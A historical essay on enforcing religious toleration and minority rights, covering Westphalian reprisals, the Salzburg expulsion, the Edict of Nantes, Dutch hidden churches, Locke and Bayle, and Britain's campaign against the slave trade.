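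The Protestant rulers of Prussia, Hesse-Kassel and Hanover took reprisals against Catholics in their own lands without waiting three years for the courts. Hanover, whose elector was also King George I of Britain, closed the Catholic church in Celle, and Prussia acted against Catholics in Minden and Halberstadt. The Protestant body at the Diet compiled a list of 432 grievances from across the Empire. Emperor Charles VI objected to the princes' acting on their own authority, but he also pressed Karl Philipp to back down. Karl Philipp returned the nave early in 1720, then moved his court from Heidelberg to Mannheim.

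The Calvinists of Heidelberg got their church back within months, which no court in the Empire would likely have achieved. But the Catholics of Celle, who had done nothing to them, lost their own church because they shared the faith of a prince they had never met. Catholic minorities in Protestant lands also had rights under the treaty, and the Protestant princes violated those rights to enforce the Calvinists' rights.

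Reprisals of this kind work only if the offending ruler cares about fellow believers abroad and the ruler threatening him has some of them within reach. Both conditions held in 1719 because the Peace of Westphalia had left minorities scattered over so many territories. The mutual danger gave princes a reason to treat minorities well even if they despised their beliefs. But each reprisal could also have provoked another, and for some months in 1719 a religious war seemed possible. Charles VI probably did as much as the reprisals to prevent one, since Karl Philipp could obey his emperor instead of giving in to heretics.

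### The Salzburg expulsion, 1731–32

Salzburg was a Catholic territory under a prince-archbishop, with thousands of Lutheran miners and farmers in its mountain valleys, most of whom had worshipped in secret. Starting in 1684, an earlier archbishop had expelled several hundred people from the Defereggen valley, in winter and without proper notice, and had kept all children under fifteen to raise them as Catholics. When Protestant estates protested, he replied that the exiles were not true Lutherans but heretics of some other kind, whom the treaty did not cover. Five years later the emperor obtained permission for the children to join their parents, but only fourteen did.

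On 31 October 1731 Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian ordered the remaining Protestants to leave. Under section 37 they should have had at least three years, but Firmian called them rebels and gave landless people eight days and householders at most about three months. Children under twelve were again to stay behind. In November Austrian troops rounded up unmarried farmhands and servants and marched them over the border.

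The Protestants had already sent delegates to the Diet at Regensburg and to Berlin, where Prussian officials questioned them about doctrine and certified them as Lutherans. Their protection under the treaty depended on this certification. King Frederick William I of Prussia threatened to retaliate against his Catholic subjects. Charles VI, who needed Protestant votes for his daughter's succession to the Habsburg lands, wrote to Firmian asking him to follow the law. Britain and the Dutch also applied pressure, though British ministers limited theirs in case the Austrians raised the treatment of Catholics in Ireland.

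Firmian gave way in part. Families could remain until 23 April 1732 and had three years to dispose of their property. Between April and August, more than 20,000 people left for Prussia in 26 columns of about 800 each. Several hundred died on the way. By some counts, more than 30,000 people emigrated in all, including those who went to the Dutch Republic, Hanover and the British colony of Georgia. The archbishop took a tenth of their belongings as an exit tax. A Prussian agent tried to sell the emigrants' farms, valued at about 2.5 million thalers, but buyers paid only a quarter to a half of their worth, and little of that in cash. The emigrants recovered about 300,000 thalers, or 12 percent of the valuation.

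Protestant pressure therefore won the Salzburgers months, some money and somewhere to go, but not three years' notice, let alone the patient toleration of section 34. Plague had emptied parts of East Prussia, and their protector, Frederick William, wanted farmers there quickly, so his offer of land and tax relief left out the notice period. To make room, he expelled Mennonites (an Anabaptist group) who refused military service. They belonged to none of the three recognised churches, and no prince threatened reprisals on their behalf.

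In 1734 Charles VI began removing Protestants from the Salzkammergut, a Habsburg district next to Salzburg. He did not want to lose subjects to Prussia, so he sent about 4,000 of them to Transylvania and Hungary, at the far end of his own dominions. Salzburg's Protestants held the same beliefs and faced a Catholic ruler in the same years, but they could choose a Protestant country, and their ruler, Firmian, had to revise his orders, while those in the Salzkammergut had to go where the emperor sent them. The two groups' different positions under the treaty explain at least part of this, although Charles was far more powerful than Firmian, and no one in Germany could easily have threatened him.

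### The argument over "Westphalian sovereignty"

Textbooks on international relations long dated the system of sovereign states to 1648. The Theopolis Institute's *Myth of 1648* (2017) quotes the historian Benno Teschke, a critic of this view, summarizing it. On this view, exclusive control over armies, diplomacy and treaty-making replaced the overlapping authority of feudal lords, the Empire and the Church. Political scientists therefore use "Westphalian sovereignty" for the idea that no outside authority may interfere in a state's domestic affairs.

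The treaties are an odd foundation for that idea. Article VIII confirmed the German rulers' territorial rights and let them make alliances, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the peace itself. Steiger points out that they remained subject to imperial laws and courts. Repgen adds that the right to ally with foreign states was already customary and caused little controversy at the congress. He attributes its later fame to nineteenth- and twentieth-century historians who took the strong nation-state as their standard. The treaties with France and Sweden also did not create an independent Dutch Republic, despite the common belief that they did, and contain nothing about its legal relation to the Empire.

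The political scientist Andreas Osiander developed this criticism in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001). He argued that the treaties did not concern sovereignty, and that later writers had adopted anti-Habsburg wartime propaganda that portrayed France and Sweden as rescuing small states from a universal empire. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, still uses "Westphalian" for the rule against outside interference, but observes that the 1648 terms broke it by dictating how princes must treat religious minorities. He argues that rulers have always professed the rule and set it aside when it suited them. Derek Croxton, a historian of the congress, doubts that the diplomats meant to establish a system of sovereign states, but thinks that their practice of negotiating as independent powers helped the idea develop. Steiger similarly sees the treaties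 as confirming an order in which powers stood side by side, with neither pope nor emperor above them. Powers such as France and Sweden could be sovereign in this sense while a lesser ruler, such as a count in Swabia, remained under strict limits.

Other scholars read the treaty as a constitution for the Empire. Dieter Wyduckl, in *The Imperial Constitution and Imperial Doctrine of Public Law*, describes it as a foundation that supported the Empire for more than a century and a half. In a 2007 paper that *Did the Peace of Westphalia Create the Modern Secular State* summarises, Benjamin Straumann argues that the treaty created a secular legal order by limiting rulers' authority over religion and protecting religious freedoms of an early liberal kind. On this reading, rulers no longer had authority over private worship. The historian Patrick Milton, who emphasises enforcement, has shown that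 imperial courts could authorise neighbouring princes to intervene against a ruler who abused his subjects, so a German prince's authority was conditional.

Repgen would dispute the liberal part of this. He argues that the negotiators took the great churches as given and looked for wording that would let them coexist, while keeping the principle of a state church at home. In his view, they did not start their legal thinking from the individual, as Enlightenment writers later did. The text partly supports both readings. Section 34 gives freedom of conscience to persons, including a Lutheran who later converts, which a pure bargain between churches would not have needed. But it covers only members of three churches, which shows that the negotiators had those churches' coexistence in mind. People can draft something close to an individual right without accepting the reasons philosophers later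 gave for it.

### Rules, exhaustion or the balance of power

The religious terms stayed in force unchanged until about 1800, and Repgen stresses that they were respected throughout. Princes seized most of the remaining church lands in 1803 to compensate themselves for territory that France had taken west of the Rhine, and the Empire dissolved in 1806. Neither event had much to do with conflict between Catholics and Protestants.

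Exhaustion from the Thirty Years War better explains why the parties signed the treaties than why the religious settlement lasted for the next century and a half. The war had killed between 4.5 and 8 million people. Even so, the talks on religion took almost three years, with Protestants still counting 53 unresolved differences of principle in late 1646, and the armies fought until the treaties were signed. By 1719, when princes were again taking reprisals, this time over a church nave, hardly anyone who remembered the war was alive, yet the princes did not fight.

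The balance of power is a stronger explanation for why the settlement lasted. Ferdinand III conceded only after the Swedes destroyed his army at Jankau in 1645, and each later success in defending a minority depended on some prince with troops or votes. Where the balance overwhelmingly favoured the Catholic side, as in Austria, minorities had no guaranteed minimum of protection. But after 1648 Sweden declined, Prussia rose, and the Habsburgs recovered their strength in wars against the Ottomans, and the settlement survived, even though smaller shifts in power had broken the settlement of 1555.

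The rules probably explain the difference. They gave rulers fewer chances to gain by converting, voting or litigating, so a shift in power benefited the winner less. They also made breaches easier to recognise. Firmian could dispute whether his subjects were Lutherans or rebels, but anyone could see whether he had given them three years to leave. This helped rulers with different interests unite against a violation, and it gave an emperor who wanted to stay out of trouble something definite to demand. The rules still had to be enforced by others, and a determined ruler could break them and accept the penalty, as Firmian more or less did.

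By Rawls's standard, the peace began as a modus vivendi, and it is less clear whether it became anything more. The treaty left the Habsburg emperor Joseph II free to persecute Protestants in his hereditary lands, yet he granted them toleration in 1781. That looks like a change of conviction, though he also wanted industrious subjects. But in 1837, a generation after the Empire ended, the archbishop of Salzburg urged a later emperor to expel several hundred Protestants from the Zillertal in Tyrol, and they left for Prussia that year.

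## The Edict of Nantes, 1598 to 1685: toleration that the stronger side revoked

In April 1598 King Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which ended almost forty years of civil war between Catholics and Huguenots, the French Calvinists. The German settlements of 1555 and 1648 relied on a patchwork of territories under different rulers, but France had a single king. Its Protestants lived scattered among a Catholic majority, so giving them their own territory would have meant breaking up the kingdom. Henry had led the Huguenots in war before he became a Catholic in 1593 to secure his throne. His edict let them live and worship under a Catholic crown until his grandson Louis XIV revoked it in 1685.

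### What the edict granted

Article 6, in the text of Musée protestant's *Édit de Nantes* (2014), allowed Protestants to live anywhere in France without anyone questioning them about religion or making them act against their conscience. The edict limited where they could worship publicly. They could hold services where they had done so openly and repeatedly in 1596 and up to August 1597, in places that a peace edict of 1577 had allowed, and on the outskirts of one more town in each administrative district. Great nobles could open services in their houses to anyone who wished to come, while lesser nobles could invite up to thirty people besides their families. The edict banned Protestant services at court, in Paris and within five leagues (about 20 kilometres) of the city.

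The edict also opened every public office to Protestants, along with schools, universities and hospitals, and it forbade anyone to take children from their parents to baptise them in the other faith. In return, Protestants had to pay tithes to the Catholic clergy and keep Catholic holidays, when a craftsman could not work even behind closed doors if passers-by or neighbours could hear him. Catholic worship was to resume everywhere, including in towns where Huguenots had stopped it. These terms are close to Forst's permission conception of toleration, with Protestants as the subordinate group, and Henry's officials referred throughout to "the so-called Reformed religion".

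Protestants had little reason to trust the parlements, the high courts that judged appeals and registered royal laws. The edict therefore set up special chambers for their lawsuits. Those at Bordeaux, Grenoble and Castres had to judge with equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants unless both parties agreed otherwise. The Paris chamber, which at first also served Normandy and Brittany, had a president and sixteen councillors, but the edict reserved only one seat for a Protestant.

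### Fortified towns and the king's word

The edict's terms would not help the Huguenots if a later king ignored them. Henry addressed this fear in two royal warrants separate from the edict. The warrant of 30 April, printed in Henri IV's *Édit de Nantes*, let them keep for eight years all the garrisoned towns and castles they had held in August 1597. The crown would pay up to 180,000 écus a year for the garrisons, plus a further sum for those in Dauphiné. A new governor needed a certificate from the local church assembly that he was a Protestant and a good man. The earlier warrant provided another 45,000 écus a year for "secret affairs" that the king did not want specified.

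According to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*, the parlements registered the edict's articles, so a king could repeal them only by the same procedure, but he could withdraw the warrants at will. The Huguenots knew this, and the April warrant records that they had not pressed Henry for a "more authentic" legal form because they trusted his word. The towns meant to protect every other right were granted by warrant, so they had the weakest legal protection, and they depended on money from the king they were meant to guard against.

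The commitment problem that Fearon described was acute here because one party was much stronger. The Huguenots could safely disarm only if no later king would then attack them, and Henry could not bind his successors. Keeping their arms partly solved this, since a king who broke the edict would have to besiege one town after another. But the same walls also allowed the towns to refuse royal taxes. World History Encyclopedia's *Henry IV of France & the Edict of Nantes* describes more than 100 towns that became "states within the state", with their own political assemblies, fortresses and dealings with foreign powers, notably England. Even a king who had no wish to suppress Protestant worship would have found that hard to accept.

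The arrangement did not long outlive Henry, whom a Catholic fanatic murdered in 1610. Trouble began in Béarn, a Protestant principality in the Pyrenees that Henry had inherited. Its rulers had confiscated the Catholic clergy's property, and the clergy still did not have it back. In 1617 Louis XIII's council decided to unite Béarn with France and apply the Edict of Nantes there. In 1620 the king arrived with troops, restored Catholic worship in full and replaced the Protestant council with an all-Catholic parlement. Huguenots across France took this as an attack on their cause. The all-Catholic court gave them some grounds for this view, but Béarn's Protestants had been no more willing than the Catholics to share a territory they controlled.

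Musée protestant's *The last religious wars (1621-1629)* recounts three wars that followed. In 1621 a Protestant assembly at La Rochelle, to which many Protestant churches refused to send delegates, raised taxes and soldiers and asked the king of England for protection. The duke of Rohan, who led the Huguenots in the south, minted coins resembling the king's and later negotiated with Spain, by then France's enemy. An English fleet came to help La Rochelle in 1627, but Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, starved the city into surrender in October 1628, when only about 5,000 inhabitants were still alive. Each appeal abroad was a reasonable precaution for a minority that distrusted its king, but it also gave him better grounds for treating them as rebels.

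The Peace of Alès in 1629, which the Edict of Nîmes confirmed, let the Huguenots go on worshipping but took away their fortresses and political assemblies. This addressed the crown's security concerns but left the Huguenots dependent on the king's goodwill.

### How Louis XIV took the edict apart

The worship rights lasted another 56 years with no Protestant army behind them. The Huguenots' good behaviour was probably part of the reason. World History Encyclopedia's *Louis XIV and the Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* notes that a royal declaration of 1652 recognised their loyalty and promised to maintain the edict, although the crown withdrew the declaration four years later. Foreign policy mattered more. Richelieu needed Protestant allies against the Habsburgs, and Louis XIV was at war for much of his early reign. David van der Linden (2022), in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*,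 points out that forced conversion during a foreign war risked opening a second front inside France.

Louis XIV therefore began by using the law against Protestants. In memoirs written for his son between 1661 and 1672, he wrote that he would respect what his predecessors had granted but keep it "within the narrowest limits that justice and propriety would permit". Musée protestant's *Legal harassment (1661-1685)* counts 75 restrictive decrees from 1661 to 1678 and another hundred by 1685. Royal commissioners reviewed each church's right to exist and ordered it to close if the congregation could not prove that it had worshipped there in 1596 or 1597. In five years they closed more than 250 of about 700 churches. The German treaty of 1648 also relied on a past date, but there the date protected minorities because neighbouring princes and courts with judges of both faiths could insist on it.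 In France the king's own men judged the proof, and the only appeal was to his council.

Other decrees allowed Protestant funerals only at night, shut Protestants out of most guilds, and in 1680 made it illegal to convert to Protestantism. From 1681 the authorities could take Protestant children from their parents, and they treated a child's conversion as valid from the age of seven. Louis also abolished the mixed courts, which he later described as provisional. The edict itself gave him some warrant for this, since it provided for merging the chambers at Castres and Bordeaux into the parlements once the reasons for them had ceased. Church lawyers argued more broadly that the edict should be read strictly because the Huguenots had extorted it by force in wartime, although their arms had also made the king's promise credible.

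Decrees did not produce enough converts. Musée protestant's *The anti-Reform policy (1661-1685)* records that on 18 March 1681 Louis's war minister, the marquis of Louvois, authorised officials to lodge soldiers in Protestant homes. The soldiers looted the houses and mistreated the families until the families renounced their faith. People called these operations *dragonnades*, after the dragoons who carried out many of them. In Languedoc in 1683, pastors held services on the ruins of demolished churches and some communities armed themselves. Royal troops then killed around 4,000 Protestants. When the billeting spread in 1685, whole towns converted, sometimes before the soldiers arrived. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau*, about twenty Reformed churches were still active that October.

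Louis signed the revocation at Fontainebleau on 18 October 1685. In the English text in Modern History Sourcebook's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes, October 22, 1685*, he says that the "better and the greater part" of the Huguenots had become Catholic, which made the old edict useless. He ordered the demolition of every remaining Protestant church, banned Protestant worship even in private houses, and required all newborn children to be raised as Catholics. He called the new edict "perpetual and irrevocable", as Henry had called the old one.

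The last article nonetheless allowed Protestants to stay in France unmolested until God enlightened them, provided they did not meet for worship. Van der Linden calls this a ruse, probably meant to placate Protestant rulers abroad. He quotes a letter, sent three weeks later, in which Louvois told the royal official in Normandy to billet more soldiers on the most stubborn Protestants to rid them of their "false idea" of the edict.

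### Those who fled and those who stayed

Pastors had two weeks to convert or leave, but all other Protestants had to stay. Laymen caught leaving faced the galleys, and women faced prison and the loss of their property. In Normandy, eight navy ships patrolled the coast, and officials searched every vessel going down the Seine from Rouen to Le Havre. The Peace of Augsburg had at least let dissenters sell their property and emigrate, and German rulers often wanted them gone. Louis did not expect sincere conversions from the adults, but he hoped to convert their children and grandchildren, which he could hardly do if the families left France.

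Van der Linden estimates that about 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had escaped by 1700. Most went to Switzerland, England, the Dutch Republic and the German lands. He argues that their departure did not ruin the French economy, as older accounts claimed, because taxation and war did far more damage and Catholics soon took over the trades they left. Many refugees lived on charity or poorly paid work, and some went home to recover their property.

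The revocation helped William III of England and the Netherlands assemble a mostly Protestant alliance against Louis, but the war of 1689 to 1697 ended in stalemate, and the peace did nothing for the Huguenots either. Inside France, congregations met in forests and caves. From 1702 Protestants in the Cévennes mountains, many too young to have seen a Huguenot church, fought the king's troops in a revolt that took years to suppress. The crown recognised Protestant marriages in 1787, and the revolutionaries decreed religious freedom in 1789.

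Historians disagree about whether the edict could have lasted. Jean Orcibal, Élisabeth Labrousse and Mack Holt have argued that the monarchy always meant it as a step towards reunion with Rome. Henry did write in the preamble that God had not yet allowed all his subjects to worship in one form. But rulers routinely expressed hopes for religious reunion, and the Peace of Augsburg contained one too, though nobody was planning to revoke it. Van der Linden puts more emphasis on memories of the wars. The edict's first two articles ordered both sides to forget the wars and forbade them to reproach each other. Neither side obeyed, and by the 1660s people who had not lived through the massacres and sieges were citing them to demand retribution.

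Memory helps explain why ordinary Catholics supported the persecution, but not why Louis revoked the edict in 1685. He had made peace with the Dutch in 1678 and signed a truce with Spain and the Empire in 1684, and in the preamble to the revocation he said the truce had left him free to act. He also wanted to repair his standing as a Catholic king after quarrelling with the pope and failing to help Vienna against the Ottomans in 1683. By Rawls's test, the settlement was an unusually clear case of a modus vivendi. It is less clear whether a longer war would have saved the edict, because little of it remained by 1684.

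### Dutch churches disguised as houses

Dutch Catholics never had anything like the Edict of Nantes. The Union of Utrecht, the 1579 alliance of provinces rebelling against Spain, guaranteed that everyone would remain free in religion and that nobody would be questioned about it, but it had no means of enforcement. By 1581 the rebels had outlawed Catholic worship throughout their territory, partly because they saw Catholics as potential traitors. According to the historian Genji Yasuhira's *Catholic Survival in the Dutch Republic* (2024), Catholics still made up between a quarter and a third of the population in the mid-seventeenth century, excluding the heavily Catholic lands in the south. The city of Utrecht alone had fourteen Catholic churches in the second half of the century, all illegal.

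The Dutch called such a church a *schuilkerk*, or hidden church. It occupied a house, warehouse or barn and looked like one from the street, though it might have an altar and baroque paintings inside. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Birth of Religious Toleration*, which summarises two articles by the historian Benjamin Kaplan, counts twenty Catholic hidden churches in Amsterdam in 1700, plus six Mennonite ones and four belonging to other groups. The authorities knew where they were, and in 1691 Amsterdam's rulers set terms for a new one. Its entrance had to be on a back street, and worshippers could not park sleds on the main street or wait there for each other after Mass. They also had to keep prayer books and rosaries out of sight.

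Kaplan explains this by saying that most Europeans still believed a town was a religious community as well as a civic one. Open Catholic worship in a Calvinist town would have shown that the community was no longer united. The town could still appear united if everyone pretended the worship was a household's private business, as the treaty of 1648 also allowed for some German minorities. The pretence let people "tolerate knowingly what they could not bring themselves to accept fully". He finds thousands of similar buildings across Europe, as well as embassy chapels where native dissenters attended services on what the law came to treat as foreign soil.

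If Kaplan is right, many people could not bear the public affront of the Mass, and a blank house front was enough to remove it without anyone having to change his mind about the Mass itself. But this works only for people who object to the affront. A strict Calvinist who worried about the souls of the people inside had as much reason to worry as before, and Calvinist ministers kept pressing the magistrates to enforce the law.

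Yasuhira accepts much of this but thinks Kaplan makes the Catholics too passive, as if they had simply withdrawn into their homes. He gives the example of Johannes Wachtelaer, a priest from an elite Utrecht family whom the city court prosecuted in 1639. Wachtelaer used his rank and connections to petition the authorities in defense of himself and the sacred spaces inside Catholic homes. Yasuhira believes Catholics like him helped decide where the public sphere began. The case also shows how insecure the arrangement was, since a priest with fewer connections might have had nobody to petition.

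Even so, Dutch Catholics kept their churches through the century in which the Huguenots lost theirs. According to Catharijneconvent's *Rapport Schuilkerken*, hidden churches remained necessary until freedom of religion arrived at the end of the eighteenth century. Part of the explanation is that the Huguenots made up less than 5 percent of the French population in 1685. Power in the Dutch Republic also lay with provinces and towns, so no single ruler could have ended toleration everywhere by decree. It may also have helped that Dutch Catholics had few legal privileges for their enemies to attack. Secrecy alone cannot explain the difference, because Louis XIV banned worship in private houses too and had the soldiers to enforce the ban.

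### Can force produce belief?

The Dutch Republic also sheltered two of the best-known critics of persecution. Pierre Bayle, a Huguenot philosopher, lived in Rotterdam, and his brother, a pastor, died in a French prison in November 1685. John Locke, an English exile, wrote his letter on toleration in Holland that same winter. Both were answering an old argument from scripture. *Locke on Religious Toleration*, by the historian Mark Goldie, explains that St Augustine had read the words "compel them to come in", from a parable in Luke's Gospel, as Christ's permission to coerce people who strayed from the church.

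In *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, Locke doubted that persecutors cared about souls, since many of them seemed careless of their own. His main argument was that a magistrate's only tool is force, while true religion consists in inward belief. Fines and prisons can make a man attend church, but he cannot believe on command. Persecution for the sake of salvation is therefore irrational, whichever church is right.

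Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, replied in 1690. He agreed that force cannot directly implant a belief, but argued that it may help "indirectly and at a distance", in a passage he defended in his *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). He thought most people hold their religion out of habit and never examine it. He did not wish to defend the use of dragoons, but he thought moderate penalties could make people listen to arguments they would otherwise avoid, and those arguments could then persuade them.

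In *A third letter for toleration*, Locke replied that such penalties stop as soon as a person conforms, whether or not he has considered anything, and that there is "nothing easier, than to profess in Words". In his preamble, Louis XIV treated mass conversions under duress as proof that the work of conversion was done, which supports Locke's point, as does the revolt in the Cévennes. But Proast's phrase "at a distance" can cover a long time, and the Habsburgs made Austria and Bohemia overwhelmingly Catholic over several generations by controlling schools, pulpits and books, so Locke's argument is too strong as a general claim about what force can achieve.

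Locke had other arguments that do not depend on psychology. One was that every ruler thinks his own religion is true, so rulers with the power to enforce the truth would in practice enforce Catholicism in France and Islam in Turkey. Bayle made this the centre of his *Philosophical Commentary*, which began to appear in 1686. He argued that if God had commanded the true church to use force, every church that believed itself true would have to obey, and Christians would be obliged to fight each other endlessly. Catholics also could not complain when Protestants persecuted them.

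A persecutor can reply that the command applies only to the true church, and that other churches would be mistaken to follow it. Bayle answered that people can act only on what they believe to be true, so the command cannot single out the true church in practice. This argument is persuasive to anyone who might one day be on the losing side. Louis XIV had little to fear from the Huguenots in 1685, although Catholics in Ireland and England had good reason to fear Protestants who had heard about the dragoons. Bayle also held that a person must follow his conscience even when it is wrong, which seems to oblige a sincere persecutor to persecute. He admitted the difficulty and could say only that such a person ought to have examined his beliefs more carefully.

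Locke's toleration was broad for its time. Proast began *The Argument of the Letter concerning Toleration, Briefly Considered and Answered* by quoting, with evident alarm, Locke's statement that no pagan, Muslim or Jew should lose civil rights because of religion. But Locke excluded atheists because, he argued, someone who does not fear God has no reason to keep an oath. Bayle had already disputed this claim about behaviour in 1682, arguing that a society of atheists could live as decently as any other.

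Locke also excluded any church whose members, by joining it, put themselves in the service of a foreign prince. His example was a Muslim bound to obey the mufti of Constantinople, though English readers would have thought of Catholics and the pope. His reason was political, and a government might well need such a rule. But Dutch magistrates made the same charge against Catholics who wanted only to hear Mass. And because the Huguenots of the 1620s did not trust Louis XIII to keep the edict, they appealed to England and negotiated with Spain, which gave him better evidence for the charge than most Catholics ever gave an English king.

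## Britain's campaign against the slave trade, 1807 to 1867

In 1800 the Atlantic slave trade was legal, and ships from the United States and every seafaring nation in Europe took part in it. Over the next ten years traders landed about 609,000 captive Africans in the Americas. Britain, whose ships carried roughly half the trade, banned it for British subjects in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else. Under the religious settlements in Germany and France, each side had agreed to tolerate some worship it abhorred, but Britain refused to tolerate other nations' slave trading.

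### From a ban at home to searches at sea

After almost twenty years of campaigning without success, abolitionists changed tactics in 1806. They backed a bill to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to France, its allies and their colonies, and presented it as a war measure. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008), describes how opponents brought the House of Lords a petition from Manchester with over 400 signatures. The abolitionists answered within hours with one that had more than 2,300, and the bill passed. War had also weakened French competition in the sugar trade, and France had lost Haiti, its richest sugar colony, to a slave revolt. Parliament banned the whole slave trade in 1807.

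British planters in the West Indies had fought the ban, but once they could no longer import slaves, they did not want their foreign rivals to import them either, so they came to support a campaign against the trade abroad.

During the war against Napoleon, the navy could search neutral ships for contraband, and it seized slave ships as well. In 1810 a British court upheld the seizure of an American slave ship bound for Cuba. It presumed the trade unlawful unless the owner could prove that his own country allowed it. But the right of search ended with the war. In 1817 another British court ruled that the navy could not search a French ship in peacetime without a treaty permitting it, even though France had by then banned the trade. Although Britain had the strongest navy in the world, it now needed the consent of each country whose ships it wanted to stop.

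### Treaties, payments and mixed courts

In 1814 the foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, came home with a peace treaty that let France resume the slave trade for five years. More than 750,000 people, in a country of about 12 million, signed petitions against it. Castlereagh privately thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations, writing that "Morals were never well taught by the sword", and he tried to buy their agreement instead.

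| Country | What Britain gave | What Britain obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | £300,000, and forgiveness of the rest of a £600,000 loan | A ban north of the equator (1815), then searches and mixed courts (1817) |
| Spain | £400,000 | A full ban from 1820, searches and mixed courts (1817) |
| Netherlands | No payment | A full ban (1814), searches and mixed courts (1818) |
| Brazil | Recognition of its independence | A ban from 1830, searches and mixed courts (1826) |
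| France | Nothing; it had refused cash or a West Indian island | Mutual searches from 1831 to 1845, with trials in each country's own courts |
| United States | No payment; it wanted British goodwill during its civil war | Searches and mixed courts (1862) |

The Portuguese ban was worth less than it looked, because most of Portugal's slave ships sailed to Brazil, south of the equator.

The mixed courts opened in 1819, and the busiest was at Freetown in Sierra Leone. A warship of either treaty partner could stop a merchant ship of either country. If the officers found slaves on board, they put a small crew on the ship and sailed it to a court, where a registrar questioned witnesses from both vessels. One judge from each country then decided the case, with no appeal. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose between two arbitrators, one from each country. When the court condemned a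 ship, officials auctioned it, the captors usually received prize money, and the captives received certificates of freedom. When the judges agreed that the seizure was wrongful, the ship sailed on with the captives still on board.

The Freetown courts condemned 484 ships and released 29. They were less international than the treaties intended. Of 109 cases in the British-Brazilian court there, British judges decided 81 alone because no Brazilian judge was present. The two judges agreed in 18 of the other 28. In the remaining ten, the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country, so the outcome depended on which country's arbitrator was drawn by lot.

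Traders had several ways to escape capture. Many carried two flags and two sets of papers, and hoisted whichever flag the approaching warship had no right to search. Until Spain accepted a new clause in 1835 and Portugal did so in 1842, their ships could also go free if they carried shackles and planks for a slave deck but no slaves. Local officials also helped the traders. In 1836, long after the Spanish ban took effect, a Havana newspaper ran an advertisement for newly imported Africans.

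### Coercing Portugal and Brazil

When Portugal refused a stronger treaty, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to seize Portuguese slave ships and take them before purely British courts. Viscount Palmerston, then foreign secretary, wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", since several of its colonies "would suit us remarkably well". Portugal protested that the act was a flagrant violation of international law, but it signed the treaty in 1842.

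Brazil's agreement to the mixed courts expired in March 1845, and its government would not renew it. Another clause in its treaty with Britain called the slave trade piracy, and any nation could try pirates. In August Parliament relied on this clause to pass the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships. Martinez considers this a debatable reading of the law. The trade grew anyway, partly because Parliament had raised demand in 1846 by equalising the duties on sugar, which let Brazil's slave-grown crop compete in British shops.

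By then many people in Britain had lost patience with the patrols. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against a motion to abandon the treaties and withdraw the African squadron. Some abolitionists had also wanted the squadron withdrawn because, as Quakers, they opposed all military force. That year British warships began attacking slave ships inside Brazilian harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and enforced it. Imports fell from more than 30,000 people in 1850 to about 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853.

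Brazilian opinion had also been turning against the trade, so the warships were probably not the only cause. But the speed of the collapse shows that the trade was weakest where captives were landed and sold, because a government that wanted to stop the landings could police its own beaches and markets, while the navy could never watch a whole ocean. Cuba, the last large importer, did not do this until the 1860s.

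The slave trade was also unusually exposed to outside pressure. It crossed the high seas, where no state had territorial authority, so Britain could attack it for decades without invading another country. Slavery on Brazilian plantations was beyond the navy's reach and lasted until 1888.

### Twenty million pounds for the owners

In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies and voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners, or roughly £25 for each of about 800,000 enslaved people. The enslaved people received nothing. Most also had to compensate their former owners with labour, working as "apprentices" without pay for most of the week until Parliament ended the arrangement in 1838.

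The sum was enormous for the time. Britain's national debt was more than twice its annual income, and officials expected raising the money to require a 4 percent increase in all taxes for ten years. The best argument for paying was that the planters had enough influence to delay abolition, and money gave them a reason to accept it. In the earlier bargaining example, side B would accept a rights floor only if it lost little by doing so, and a payment can make up for a larger loss. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war rather than such a bargain.

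But a buyout pays people for their power to obstruct, not for what they have suffered. Parliament also treated the owners' claim to human property as deserving compensation, but gave no weight to the former slaves' claim to unpaid wages. The payments to Spain and Portugal were much the same, except that those governments took the money and then did little for years.

### What the campaign cost, and why Britain paid

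The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate it cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent between 1975 and 1996.

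| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
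| Total as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78 |

The lines add up to 1.95. The difference between this and the stated total is exactly the figure for West African exports, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out to avoid counting the same goods twice.

Government spending, in the first two lines, comes to only 0.14 percent. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost by no longer buying and shipping slaves. British colonies supplied 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15 percent by the middle of the century. The estimate therefore depends on how well British traders and planters would have done without abolition, which nobody can observe. Lost profits from slave trading are an odd thing to call a sacrifice, although they measure what Britain was willing to give up.

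The campaign also led to about 5,000 British deaths. Most were sailors in the West Africa Squadron, and disease killed far more of them than fighting. Soldiers in West African garrisons and officials of the Freetown court died as well.

Kaufmann and Pape doubt that a belief in universal human equality explains all this. The movement's core members were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who thought God would punish England for slavery. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt order, and attacking slavery was a way of reforming their own country. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s, but British politics was so evenly balanced that their support could decide who governed. In 1832 they helped the Whigs win and demanded emancipation in return.

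In the sixteenth century, the fear that God punished whole communities for allowing sin led rulers to suppress heresy. In Britain, much the same fear later helped to end the slave trade. It made people willing to sacrifice a great deal, but it did not make them right, and most people now think the rulers were wrong to suppress heresy.

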